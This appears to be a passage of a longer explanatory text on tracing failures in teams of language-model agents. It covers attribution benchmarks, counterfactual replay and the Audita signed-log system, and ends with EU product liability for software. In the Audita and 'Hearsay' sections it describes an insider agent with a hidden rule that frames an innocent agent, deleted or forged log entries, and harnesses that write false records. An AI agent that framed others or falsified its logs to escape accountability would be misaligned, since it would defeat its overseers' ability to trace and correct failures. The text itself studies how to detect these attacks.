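Recorded data from a car can show that a driver pressed the accelerator but not why. A team of language-model agents leaves a much wordier record because its members send each other instructions and results in writing. A language model is a program that has learned from examples to produce text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act, for instance by searching the web, running code or sending an email, and returns the results to it. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys how designers divide large tasks among such agents. Each agent gets a role, such as planning, carrying out or checking the work, and often one agent coordinates the rest. A small error, such as an invented fact or a message sent to the wrong agent, can spread through later rounds and make it hard to find where the failure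 began.

### An error that surfaces three steps later

In a hypothetical example, a shop uses four agents to compensate customers for late deliveries. The current policy refunds 10% of the price, but an old document with a 20% rate is still on file. A customer's late order cost €300, so the refund should be €30.

| Step | Agent | Input | Output | Correct for its input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | The customer's complaint | Asks for the refund rate | Yes |
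| 2 | Researcher | Request for the refund rate | Opens the old policy and reports 20% | No |
| 3 | Coordinator | A rate of 20% | Asks for 20% of €300 | Yes |
| 4 | Calculator | 20% of €300 | €60 | Yes |
| 5 | Payment agent | €60 | Pays the customer €60 | Yes |

The shop notices the failure at step 5, when too much money leaves its account. The payment agent's task is to pay the amount it is given, and it does so correctly. An investigator has to trace the €60 back through two more correct steps to reach the researcher's mistake.

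Real logs are harder to follow because the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. The team tries to recover in later steps, but these attempts also fail. A method that judges each step separately may select one of them as the error because the original click looked plausible.

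### The 2025 baseline

The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, was an early test of whether language models can trace such failures themselves. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive error in each. An error is decisive if correcting it, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the label goes to the earliest, which is step 2 in the shop example.

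In the benchmark's tests, language models received the logs in several ways, such as all at once or one step at a time. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. The method with the best agent accuracy therefore found the correct step in at most about a quarter of the cases where it named the correct agent.

A model can name the right agent and still misdiagnose the failure, because one agent may act dozens of times in a log. Suppose a model blames the shop's researcher for misspelling the customer's name. It gets full marks for the agent, but an engineer acting on this diagnosis would correct the spelling and leave the old policy on file, so the next customer would also get 20%. Agents are also easier to guess than steps. A random guess is right a quarter of the time among four agents, but less than 2% of the time among 60 steps.

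Applying the definition of a decisive error also requires some judgement. At step 1, the coordinator could have asked for the rate "in the policy now in force", and the researcher would probably have opened the right document. That earlier change also turns the failure into a success. To rule out step 1 as the decisive error, rather than step 2, an annotator has to decide that the coordinator's vaguer request was not an error, which depends on what the coordinator's role required.

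### What a fuller record adds

The Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not what it received. In the shop, such a log would show that the researcher reported 20%, but not which documents the search had returned. If the search returned only the old policy, developers would need to check the shop's filing system. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

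They built a benchmark called TraceElephant to measure the difference. It contains 220 failures from three systems, with every agent's inputs and outputs, a description of the system, and a working copy that investigators can run again. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record and measured how well a language-model agent that could search the rest identified the source of each failure:

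| Available to the diagnosing agent | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and re-runs | 67% | 33% |

The full record raised step accuracy by more than three-quarters. Inputs and the system description helped much more together than either did alone, perhaps because one needs to know an agent's role to judge whether it handled its input correctly. Re-running the system helped find the correct step in only about six more of 220 failures. In these tests, the diagnosing agent was also given the right answer to the team's task. Without it, step accuracy on the full record fell from 30% to 26%.

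TraceElephant's labels follow a different rule when one agent's task is to check another's work. If the checker misses an error it should have caught, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the checker, because the team could still have recovered up to that point. Suppose the shop adds an agent that approves refunds, and it approves the €60 refund. The failure is still attributed to the researcher under the Who&When definition, but to the new agent under TraceElephant's rule.

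TraceElephant's rule would probably attribute the Tempe crash to the operator, whose task was to catch the software's mistakes. But a checking agent, like a human operator, may be unable to do its task. For example, an approving agent that never receives the current policy can't tell that 20% is wrong.

### Inserted errors and trained attributors

Researchers can avoid some of these judgements by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures made this way. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then inserts an error, so the point where the failure began is known. According to *CatchBench* (2026), a related benchmark about how early a failure can be caught, the labels in *Who&When Pro* give the responsible agent, the decisive step and the type of failure, and the runs include text, images and video. However, inserted errors may be easier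 to recognise than those that agents make on their own.

Researchers can also use large sets of labelled failures to train a program for attribution. *AgenTracer* (2026) trained a small language model on failures labelled by replaying runs and inserting faults. On Who&When, the small model outperformed much larger general-purpose models by up to 18.18%.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, use a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a log. Their program, also called ReCast, compares the activations for each step with the average from successful runs. A small neural network then gives every step a score, taking the whole log into account, and the highest-scoring step becomes the suspect. Jin and colleagues compared ReCast with other methods by how often the top suspect matched the label:

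| Method | Who&When, automatically built teams | Who&When, hand-built team | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One | Who&When Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16% | 6% | 13% | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32% | 19% | 29% | 16% | 64% |
| Best earlier method | 40% | 24% | 31% | 26% | 83% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 36% | 27% | 91% |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. ReCast scored 91% on Who&When Pro after training on other failures from that benchmark, so it may have learned what the benchmark's inserted errors look like. A random guess is also right 26% of the time there, so the logs must have few steps to choose from. For the other columns, ReCast trained on a separate collection of 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. Its lead on the Magentic-One logs is about one failure in 90.

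We also can't use these results to measure progress since the 14.2% of 2025, because Jin and colleagues used slightly fewer logs and prepared them differently. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method learns from failed runs without any step labels. When a later step looks wrong, the method also raises the scores of the earlier steps on which that step depended. It identified 48% and 34% of the steps in the two parts of Who&When, but it was tested on only half of the logs, so we also can't tell whether it is better than ReCast. The next best method in that test scored 40% and 22% with the same underlying model.

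A short list of suspect steps may be more useful to an investigator than a single answer. On the Captain-Agent logs, ReCast ranked the labelled step in its top five 78% of the time. A high score, like the probabilities for the taxiing aircraft, is a reason to examine a step first. It does not explain what the agent did wrong, and someone still has to show that the step caused the failure.

### When experts disagree about the culprit

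All these scores assume that the label is right. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether there is always one right label. Three experts, hired after interviews and trial tasks, independently examined 289 logs. For every step, they recorded whether it had helped to cause the failure, why, and what the agent should have done. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

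If a team starts a task by writing code, for example, an analyst who expects it to search the web first will count this choice as the error. Another who considers both approaches acceptable will look for a mistake later in the log. For this reason, In and colleagues keep all three experts' answers and rank steps by how many experts selected them. A step that all three selected should be repaired first.

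When experts disagree, one of them may have missed something, so disagreement alone does not prove that there are several right answers. Agreement also varies with the question. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators who sorted failures on a software engineering benchmark into categories reached an agreement of 0.929, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The categories distinguish an agent's failure from a defect in the task, which is probably easier than choosing one step from a long log. On TraceElephant, before the annotators discussed uncertain cases, a similar measure of agreement was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step.

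An experiment can settle experts' disagreements about what would have happened, such as whether the team would have recovered if an agent had clicked on a different link. It can't settle whether the team was allowed to start with code, because that depends on the team's specification. If the shop's rules require the researcher to confirm that a policy is in force, step 2 is clearly a fault. If they also require the coordinator to ask for the current policy, step 1 is a fault too, and a label that allows only one step will be incomplete.

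In and colleagues also argue that language models seemed poor at attribution mainly because benchmarks accepted only one answer. When they sampled several answers from a model, those answers covered many of the experts' different views. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, though some of the improvement may come from allowing more attempts and accepting more answers as correct.

Sometimes no agent is responsible. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of the 100 failed runs it collected because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Jarmak's review of research and practitioners' records on coding agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), concludes that many apparent failures of the model begin elsewhere in the system. A diagnostic program that must always name an agent will name one for these failures too. "No agent" should therefore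 be a possible answer, just as the table of suspects for the taxiing aircraft needed a row for "something else".

### Replaying a failure with one action changed

Counterfactual replay tests a diagnosis by experiment instead of comparing it with a label. For a team of agents, it works like this:

1. Restore the files, databases and messages to their state just before the suspected step.
2. Replace the action at that step and leave everything earlier unchanged.
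3. Let the same agents continue on their own several times, because they may choose differently each time.
4. Go back to the same point, repeat the original action, and let the agents continue the same number of times.
5. Subtract the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the replacement.

The unchanged runs are the control. If the shop's team pays the right refund in five of five runs with the corrected action and in one of five controls, the correction raises the success rate by 80 percentage points. Without the control, an investigator would also credit the correction with successes that came from running the team again.

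*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this procedure. The tasks come from the simulated back office of an online retailer, where an agent handles late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The agent works alone, so the benchmark tests whether a model can find the decisive step, not the responsible member of a team. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failures that the agent tended to repeat. In each case, it had failed at least two of three fresh attempts, and at most one of five controls had succeeded.

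Thirteen language models received the full log of each failure, 66 steps long on average, and proposed one replacement action. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). GPT-6 Astra tied for seventh place with 42.9 points and Claude Fable 5.1 came twelfth with 36.1, though the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair.

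The controls were necessary because the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time when Canale and Soulis restarted it from a random step without changing anything. They cite another dataset on which unguided re-runs repaired only 6.9% of failures. An investigator therefore has to measure the recovery rate for the system and step in question rather than assume a standard one.

Replay also exposes a shortcut in some older benchmarks. According to Canale and Soulis, Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step would be correct 67% to 96% of the time on the collections they examined. In *ReplayRCA*, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step reduced its score from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

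A model can agree with the usual diagnosis and still propose a poor repair. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of the failures, the highest rate of any model, yet six models had higher repair scores. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna about the same failures again, it chose the same step only 74% of the time, so an accident report should not rely on a single answer.

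Diagnosing a failure afterwards also differs from preventing it. Canale and Soulis let some models supervise the same runs live and replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 points to 30.6, while three other models showed no significant change. An assurance case that relies on a supervising model should draw its evidence from live tests.

### Randomness and hidden state

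Five runs are enough to compare models over 62 failures, but they can mislead in a single case. If the team succeeds half the time with or without a correction, the success rate of the corrected runs will exceed that of the controls by 60 percentage points or more in about 5% of experiments. An investigator who tried twenty useless corrections could therefore expect about one to look this good. A result of five out of five against one out of five is much stronger evidence, and more runs cost little compared with a lawsuit.

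More runs do not help if the replay starts from the wrong state. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each state five times. In all 24 cases, the restored copies had identical digital fingerprints and behaved identically to each other. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time.

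The restored runs differed from the original because of their random numbers. A computer usually calculates these as a fixed sequence from a starting value, and the saved state did not include the program's position in that sequence. All the copies started from the same wrong position, so comparing them with each other did not reveal the error. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position, every restored run matched the original.

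Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore propose a reporting standard for anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. The claimant should restore an earlier state, change only that part of the history and run the agent again, or use a method that others have validated against such experiments. The claimant should also publish a replay certificate, a measurement of how often restored runs match the original when nothing has been changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier method that reported one. Their own test used a fixed script in place of a language model, and the final grade was the same in every case despite the differences. The test shows that a restored state can be wrong without anyone noticing, but not how often this would change a verdict.

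The history an agent sees also has to match the world it acts in. If an investigator corrects the researcher's message after the shop has paid €60, the payment agent will read "10%" while the customer already has too much money. To measure the full effect of the researcher's error, the replay has to start before step 2 or also undo the payment.

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) examined 71 old failures in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as email and music. Liu and Lu reran the recorded code unchanged and checked whether the printed text, the databases and the final test results matched the originals. With the recorded settings, 42 runs matched, and 68 matched when they also reset the random numbers before every interaction.

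Most of this difference was harmless. Ignoring the printed text gives totals of 66 and 70, because many of the mismatches were only different expiry times for login tokens, the temporary keys an app issues when someone logs in. But in four cases, the databases contained different data even though the text and test results matched.

One failure passed every check under both settings, even though the login tokens differed between them. The agent had logged in 20 times. With the random numbers reset, it received the same token every time, as in the original run, but with the recorded settings it received 20 different ones. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. The first token still worked when all 20 were different, and the program could add a playlist, but the app refused access when every login had shared one token. An investigator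 testing a correction that used the first token could therefore see it succeed in one reconstruction and fail in the other.

Discarding every replay that does not match can also leave an investigator with no evidence about more complicated failures, such as those that involve several apps. With the recorded settings, none of the 20 failures of this kind passed the checks, compared with 18 when Liu and Lu reset the random numbers.

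Canale and Soulis avoid most of these difficulties because their retailer is a simulation in which the same actions always have the same results. Before changing anything, their software repeats every recorded action and checks that each response is identical. A team working on the open web has no such guarantee, because pages change and suppliers update their models. Unless the company has kept the exact model, the agent in the replay may not be the one that failed.

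### Why a successful repair may not identify the cause

Even a perfect replay shows only that a change would have prevented the failure. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy repairs the run, but so does entering the right amount at step 40. In one real failure they studied, the agent did not send the customer a complete email. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, which raised the success rate by 60 to 80 points. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised the success rate by 60 points.

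The invented shop has the same problem:

| Change | Refund | Did the original action break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator asks for the policy now in force | Probably €30 | Only if its role required this |
| Researcher opens the current policy | €30 | Yes |
| Payment agent pays €30 | €30 | No |

Changing the payment works because whoever proposes the change already knows the right amount. The change helps this customer, but the researcher will report 20% again for the next one. To find the agent at fault, an investigator needs both the replay and a specification of each role. The payment agent's action and the researcher's both affected the outcome, but only the researcher's broke a rule.

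A failed repair does not show that an agent was blameless either. If the calculator had also made a mistake, correcting only the researcher's might still have produced the wrong refund. The five failures that no model could repair may also have involved several mistakes, since each model could change only one action. The investigator would then have to correct several steps together, as with the emergency brake, and could use a measure such as the degree of responsibility to compare the agents' parts in the failure.

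For such an investigation, a company would have to keep each agent's role, instructions and exact model version, everything the agent received and produced, and enough of the system's state to restart it, including the position in the random sequence. It would also need a tamper-evident log, because investigators who start a replay from an altered record may identify the wrong agent every time.

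## Audita and the signed record of a machine fleet

Tampering with the log is a realistic worry in a warehouse where one company built the robot carts, another supplied the planning software and a third runs the site. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines a log that reveals tampering with a method for working out which agents caused a harmful outcome. Du and Chen intend it for insurers, regulators and courts, who would still have to divide legal liability themselves.

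### One near miss, step by step

In an invented incident built from elements of Du and Chen's simulated factory, a robot cart came within 40 centimetres of a worker in a warehouse corridor. A routing agent had sent the cart down the corridor, as its rules allow. Planner A and planner B each ordered the cart to exceed the speed limit, and either order alone would have brought it too close. Planner C had also ordered the cart to exceed the limit a minute earlier, but a supervising agent halted the cart before it accelerated. When a sensor then reported that a worker had entered the corridor, the supervisor should have ordered another halt but did not.

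Every message in Audita contains the sender's identity, the command, a list of the earlier messages the sender is acting on and the change the command should produce. The sender adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. For example, planner A's order to a cart might cite a delivery request and give 3 metres a second as the speed the cart should reach. The citation counts as planner A's statement that it acted on the request, so an investigator does not have to guess what prompted the order. The cart signs a receipt when the order arrives.

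A recorder seals the log at regular intervals. It computes one short code from all the messages since the last seal and publishes the code so that every company has a copy. If anyone later changes a message, the code no longer matches. Someone can still delete a message from storage, but the sealed list keeps its identifier and its sender's name, so Audita reports the message as missing.

The operator then declares the harmful outcome as a condition that the record can confirm, such as a person and a robot being less than 50 centimetres apart, or a batch of goods being spoiled. The method does not cover harm that builds up without a moment like this, such as hearing loss from constant noise. Audita follows the citations backwards from the cart's movement and collects every message that led to it, along with the duties that applied at the time.

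Next, it removes commands that had no effect on the outcome. It removes Planner C's command because the cart never reached the specified speed.

Audita grades the remaining causes using Halpern's 2015 definition of causation and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Without the routing agent's command, the cart would not have been in the corridor, so that command has a degree of 1. The missing halt also has a degree of 1, because Audita treats the failure to take an action required by a duty as a possible cause. Removing only planner A's order or only planner B's would not have prevented the near miss, but removing both would have, so each has a degree of 1/2. Finally, Audita re-runs the incident with each proposed cause changed and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a set margin.

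The verdict has four parts, taken from the law of negligence. Duty is the set of rules that applied to an agent, breach is whether it broke one, causation is its degree of responsibility, and harm is how severe the outcome was. In the simulated factory, harm is the robot's kinetic energy when it came too close.

| Agent | What it did | Broke a duty? | Degree of responsibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
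| Router | Sent the cart down the corridor | No | 1 | Involved, not culpable |
| Planner A | Ordered an illegal speed | Yes | 1/2 | Culpable |
| Planner B | Ordered an illegal speed | Yes | 1/2 | Culpable |
| Planner C | Ordered an illegal speed that the cart never reached | Yes | 0 | In breach, but not a cause |
| Supervisor | Did not order a halt | Yes | 1 | Culpable |

### Causally involved but not culpable

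The routing agent has the highest possible degree of responsibility, yet it followed its rules. Du and Chen therefore call an agent culpable only if it both broke a duty and was a cause. Datta and colleagues also separate cause from blame, because they think blame depends on other things too, such as intention and the ability to choose. Audita uses neither of these, so its meaning of "culpable" is narrower than the everyday one.

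The distinction matters most when someone tries to frame an innocent agent. In Du and Chen's main example, an insider with a valid key makes the harm depend on an innocent agent's message. Suppose an inventory agent sends a routine message that a shelf is full. The insider's agent has a hidden rule to respond to that message by ordering a cart to a dangerous speed and citing the message, but it otherwise behaves normally. The cart then injures someone.

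Nobody has forged anything, and every signature is valid. If an investigator replays the incident without the inventory message, neither the dangerous order nor the injury occurs. The inventory agent was therefore a but-for cause, with a degree of 1, and no improvement to the log could change that. Because the agent broke no duty, Audita does not classify it as culpable. The log also contains the insider's order, signed by the insider.

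Du and Chen ran this attack and a related one in 600 simulated incidents. The innocent agent's degree rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable. This follows from the definition of culpability, as they acknowledge, so the test mainly shows that their program applies the definition correctly.

Audita can also trace the framing if each agent has a reference behaviour on file, such as what the vendor's unmodified agent would have done with the same inputs. It replays the incident with the reference behaviour in place of the insider's. If the harm then no longer depends on the inventory message, Audita issues a certificate that names the insider and grades its part in the framing.

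In the related attack, the reference behaviour would have sent another cart into the corridor, and that cart would have hit the worker whatever the innocent agent did. The insider sends a harmless command instead, so whether the worker is injured depends on the innocent agent's route. The certificate names the insider even though its command did not cause the injury. An agent could receive this grade for being more careful than its reference, but Audita would classify it as culpable only if it had also broken a duty.

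Du and Chen's formal definition of culpability also has a gap, because it requires a breach and a positive degree of responsibility but does not require that the breach caused the incident. Suppose the routing agent had also skipped a compulsory battery check that had nothing to do with the near miss. Taken literally, the definition would make the agent culpable, because it broke one duty and its lawful route was a cause of the near miss. An investigator could avoid this by replaying the incident with only the breach corrected.

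### What Audita guarantees and what no auditor can

Du and Chen prove that an agent whose own recorded conduct met its duties can never be found culpable, whatever other agents do and whatever anyone does to the sealed log. This guarantee holds only if investigators can check each duty against the agent's own messages and the inputs it received, so another agent's accusation does not count as evidence.

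The Audita paper also proves that destroying evidence cannot fully clear a component of responsibility. If someone deletes planner B's order from the log of the near miss, the remaining log doesn't show whether planner A was solely or jointly responsible for the speed, so Audita reports planner A's degree of responsibility as a range from 1/2 to 1. It reports planner B's as a range from 0 to 1/2 and notes that a message from planner B is missing. In 450 tests with deleted messages, the range always contained the true value.

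No test can both clear every agent that followed its rules and catch every wrong answer that causes harm, because an agent can follow every rule, reason consistently and still reach a harmful wrong answer. To catch every wrong answer from the record alone, a test would also have to work out the right answers, which means doing the agents' task. This limit applies to any auditor who has only the record, including a human one. For example, if an emergency brake's perception model misses a pedestrian, its messages look the same as if the road had been empty.

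### Three assumptions

The guarantees depend on the assumptions that investigators can replay the incident exactly, that agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key.

Exact replay requires the original models and random numbers. Du and Chen also run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because handling several requests together changes how the computer rounds numbers. A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot meet these conditions and would have to compare repeated runs instead. By Du and Chen's formula, the risk would then have to fall by about 30 percentage points more than the required margin, given 100 runs of each version and 95% confidence. Eight runs of each would be too few for any result to reach that confidence.

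If agents influence each other outside the recorded channel, as when one robot parks in another's way, Audita may clear an agent that was responsible. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination in their simulation outside that channel, responsibility of 0.157 went undetected. Audita did not assign too much responsibility to any agent in 1,200 incidents, so in this test the missing messages only caused it to understate responsibility.

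A stolen key is worse for innocent agents because it can get them blamed. If a thief signs an illegal speed order as planner A, the record shows planner A with both a breach and a causal role, and the guarantee for agents that follow their rules no longer protects it. Shared accounts cause a similar problem. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an email sent from an agent's account that a person could also have used. Without another record of who sent it, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke its rules.

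### A sealed log can still be false

*Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) says that a log should be sound (what it records happened), complete (it records everything it should) and tamper-proof. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot is alone in a room with a vase, and the vase breaks. The robot's log shows that its bumper touched something. The entry is true and nobody has altered it, but the robot may have hit the wall, the vase or a cat that then knocked the vase over.

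Sealing a log helps only with tampering. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on a harness, the software that runs an agent and writes its log. They gave the harness a hash chain, in which each entry carries a code calculated from the previous entry, then made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the agent's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the agent had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

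Logs can also have gaps without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, lost some of the agent's replies in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. Dai and colleagues noticed the losses only because they kept a second log outside the harness. Comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

Designers of sealed logs sometimes state this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another such system, lists completeness as a non-goal. Audita goes further, because the recipient of a message signs for it and may belong to a different company from the sender. But if planner A sends the cart an order by another route, there may be no message or receipt. Zhao therefore recommends sending important actions through a gateway that keeps its own record and is outside the agent's control. In the warehouse, the gateway could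 be a unit that relays every command to the cart's motors and that no agent can bypass.

Du and Chen write that the European Union's AI Act already requires companies to keep records for high-risk systems. According to Zhao, these duties apply only from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but does not specify which records would settle a particular dispute.

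### Tests on maths problems and simulated accidents

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school maths problems from the public GSM8K collection. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. Du and Chen inserted faults and generated three sets of 480 cases. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible. The solver made a mistake, and the aggregator would have kept it out of the final answer if it had followed its rule for combining answers.

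For the second test they built CulpaBench, a collection of more than 1,000 incidents in a simulated factory. The main comparison used five types of incident, with 300 examples of each. They included two orders that were each sufficient to cause the harm, an order that never took effect and a halt that nobody gave. The error is the total difference between the degrees a method reports and the true ones, with 0 as a perfect score:

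| Method | Maths teams | CulpaBench, average of five types |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector | Not tested | 0.900 |
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita without the correct answers | 0.159 | Not tested |

The last row is the most useful in practice because investigators seldom have an answer key. Its lead over the version with the answers is smaller than the variation between the three problem sets, so it is best to treat the two as equal.

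The comparison favours Audita because the true degrees count an agent as responsible only if it broke a duty, and Shapley values and single-message changes take no account of duties. Without its list of duties, Audita does no better on the maths teams than changing one message at a time. A fairer test would give a language model the same list and let it divide responsibility instead of naming one culprit. The comparison also used Qwen2.5-72B to read the logs, a 2024 model far behind today's best. With a smaller model from the same family, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

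The perfect score on CulpaBench calls for even more caution, because Du and Chen built the benchmark and planted the responsibility it measures. They calculated the true degrees of responsibility with separate code, and the comparison exposed an error in how Audita handled halts. But both programs use the same definitions of causation and duty, so the score shows only that Audita calculates what Du and Chen intended. A court or an accident investigator might not agree with the result.

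The incident types are based on 42 public records of robot accidents, but these do not support every type equally. None of the accidents had two independently sufficient causes, and that type comes from legal and philosophical writing about causation. Only one accident involved an error that passed along a chain of command, while 11 involved a missing safeguard, such as a failure to lock a machine before maintenance.

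CulpaBench includes 300 accidents that no agent caused, and results on these depend less on how responsibility is graded. Audita attributed none of them to an agent, while the language model attributed every one to an agent, even though its instructions offered "none" as an answer. Forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log made an innocent agent look responsible in all 450 attempts. On the signed log, the forged entries failed the signature check and the verdict did not change.

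Audita needs incidents it can re-run. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can replay, a reduced version identified the right agent in 41% of failures, compared with 51% for the best method of prompting a language model. Audita's calculation time also doubles with each additional candidate cause, from about one second for eight candidates to 62 seconds for 14. At that rate, 30 candidates would take nearly seven weeks. Du and Chen have not yet tested Audita on physical robots.

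### Who writes the duties?

When Du and Chen kept the causes of incidents the same and changed only the duties, the finding on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict must state which duties it used. Whoever writes the register therefore has great influence over the verdict, but their method takes the register as given.

The component requirements in an assurance case might supply it. This is an inference, not Du and Chen's proposal, but some assurance cases already contain suitable entries. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) gives each component of a driverless passenger ferry a contract stating its responsibility, its assumptions and its guarantees. The motion planner guarantees that its next command will keep the ferry in a safe state. It assumes, among other things, that the obstacle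 positions it receives are accurate to within an agreed margin. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) requires an argument for each component that its guarantee holds whenever its assumptions do.

*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) already uses such contracts to trace failures. It counts a component as faulty only if the component broke its guarantee while its assumptions held. In one example, component X receives a number i between 0 and 2 and guarantees an output o such that o + i ≤ 3. Component Y assumes that o ≤ 5 and guarantees an output p such that o + 2p ≥ 6. Together, the contracts guarantee that 2p ≥ i + 3.

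Suppose a log shows i = 1, o = 4 and p = 1. The system has failed, because 2p is 2 and should have been at least 4. Component Y met its guarantee, since 4 + 2 = 6, but component X violated its own, since 4 + 1 is more than 3. Component X is therefore at fault.

The people who write a register could also combine contracts in this way before the fleet starts work, to check whether harm is still possible when every agent does its duty. If it is, an accident could involve several agents without any of them being culpable.

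Audita would not work for some contracts, however. An investigator can check the ferry's motion planner from the record by comparing its commands with the obstacle positions it received. The sensing component guarantees that those positions are accurate, but its messages cannot show whether they were. Checking that would take an independent measurement, such as one from a radar on the shore. A single incident also cannot show that a component exceeded an allowed rate, such as the emergency brake's 7%.

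A company that writes its own assurance case also has a reason to set itself easy duties. Under a register copied from the rules Uber had before the Tempe crash, for instance, the operator would have been culpable and the software merely involved. When several companies own a fleet, they could negotiate the register, and an insurer or regulator could check it for duties that are missing or impossible to meet. The companies could then seal it in the same log as the messages before the machines start work, so that nobody could rewrite a duty after an accident.

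## European product liability when no component can be named

Even when duties are fairly assigned, several companies may argue for years about whose part of a machine caused an accident. Product liability law lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without showing that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules, extends liability to software, and makes claims easier when the victim cannot find out what went wrong inside the product.

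The new rules cover products that companies first sell or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. The original wording left out products from that day, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) added them. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so two robots of the same model could fall under different laws.

A directive generally binds private companies only through national law. In the summer of 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed the necessary laws. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, a victim there would normally have to sue under the existing national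 law, although courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

### What an injured pedestrian has to prove

Suppose a delivery robot, first sold in Germany in 2027, drives into a pedestrian at a crossing and breaks her leg. The robot's maker blames the software supplier that sold it the perception model, because the model failed to detect her.

Under the directive, the pedestrian has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so it can be defective without a fault in any component. If the maker and the supplier had agreed on a 7% miss rate and the model met it, the robot could still be defective, because the public may be entitled to expect that a robot on the pavement stops for people. But an injury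 alone does not prove a defect. If she had jumped off a wall just in front of the robot, the robot might still have been as safe as people are entitled to expect.

The claimant does not have to name a component, which makes her task much easier than an engineer's. Suppose, for illustration, that experts put the probability that the accident was caused by the perception model at 55%, by the planner at 25% and by the brakes at 10%, with a 10% chance that nothing was wrong with the robot. She could not prove to a high standard that any one component was responsible. But if a fault in any of the three would make the robot less safe than people are entitled to expect, the probability that the robot was defective is 90%.

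Software counts as a product whether it runs on the robot, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription. The perception model is therefore both a product and a component of the robot, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. Free, open-source software developed and supplied outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial robot is liable for its defects. The robot's maker also remains liable for updates it supplies or approves. If a retrained model in a 2028 update caused the accident, the maker could not defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

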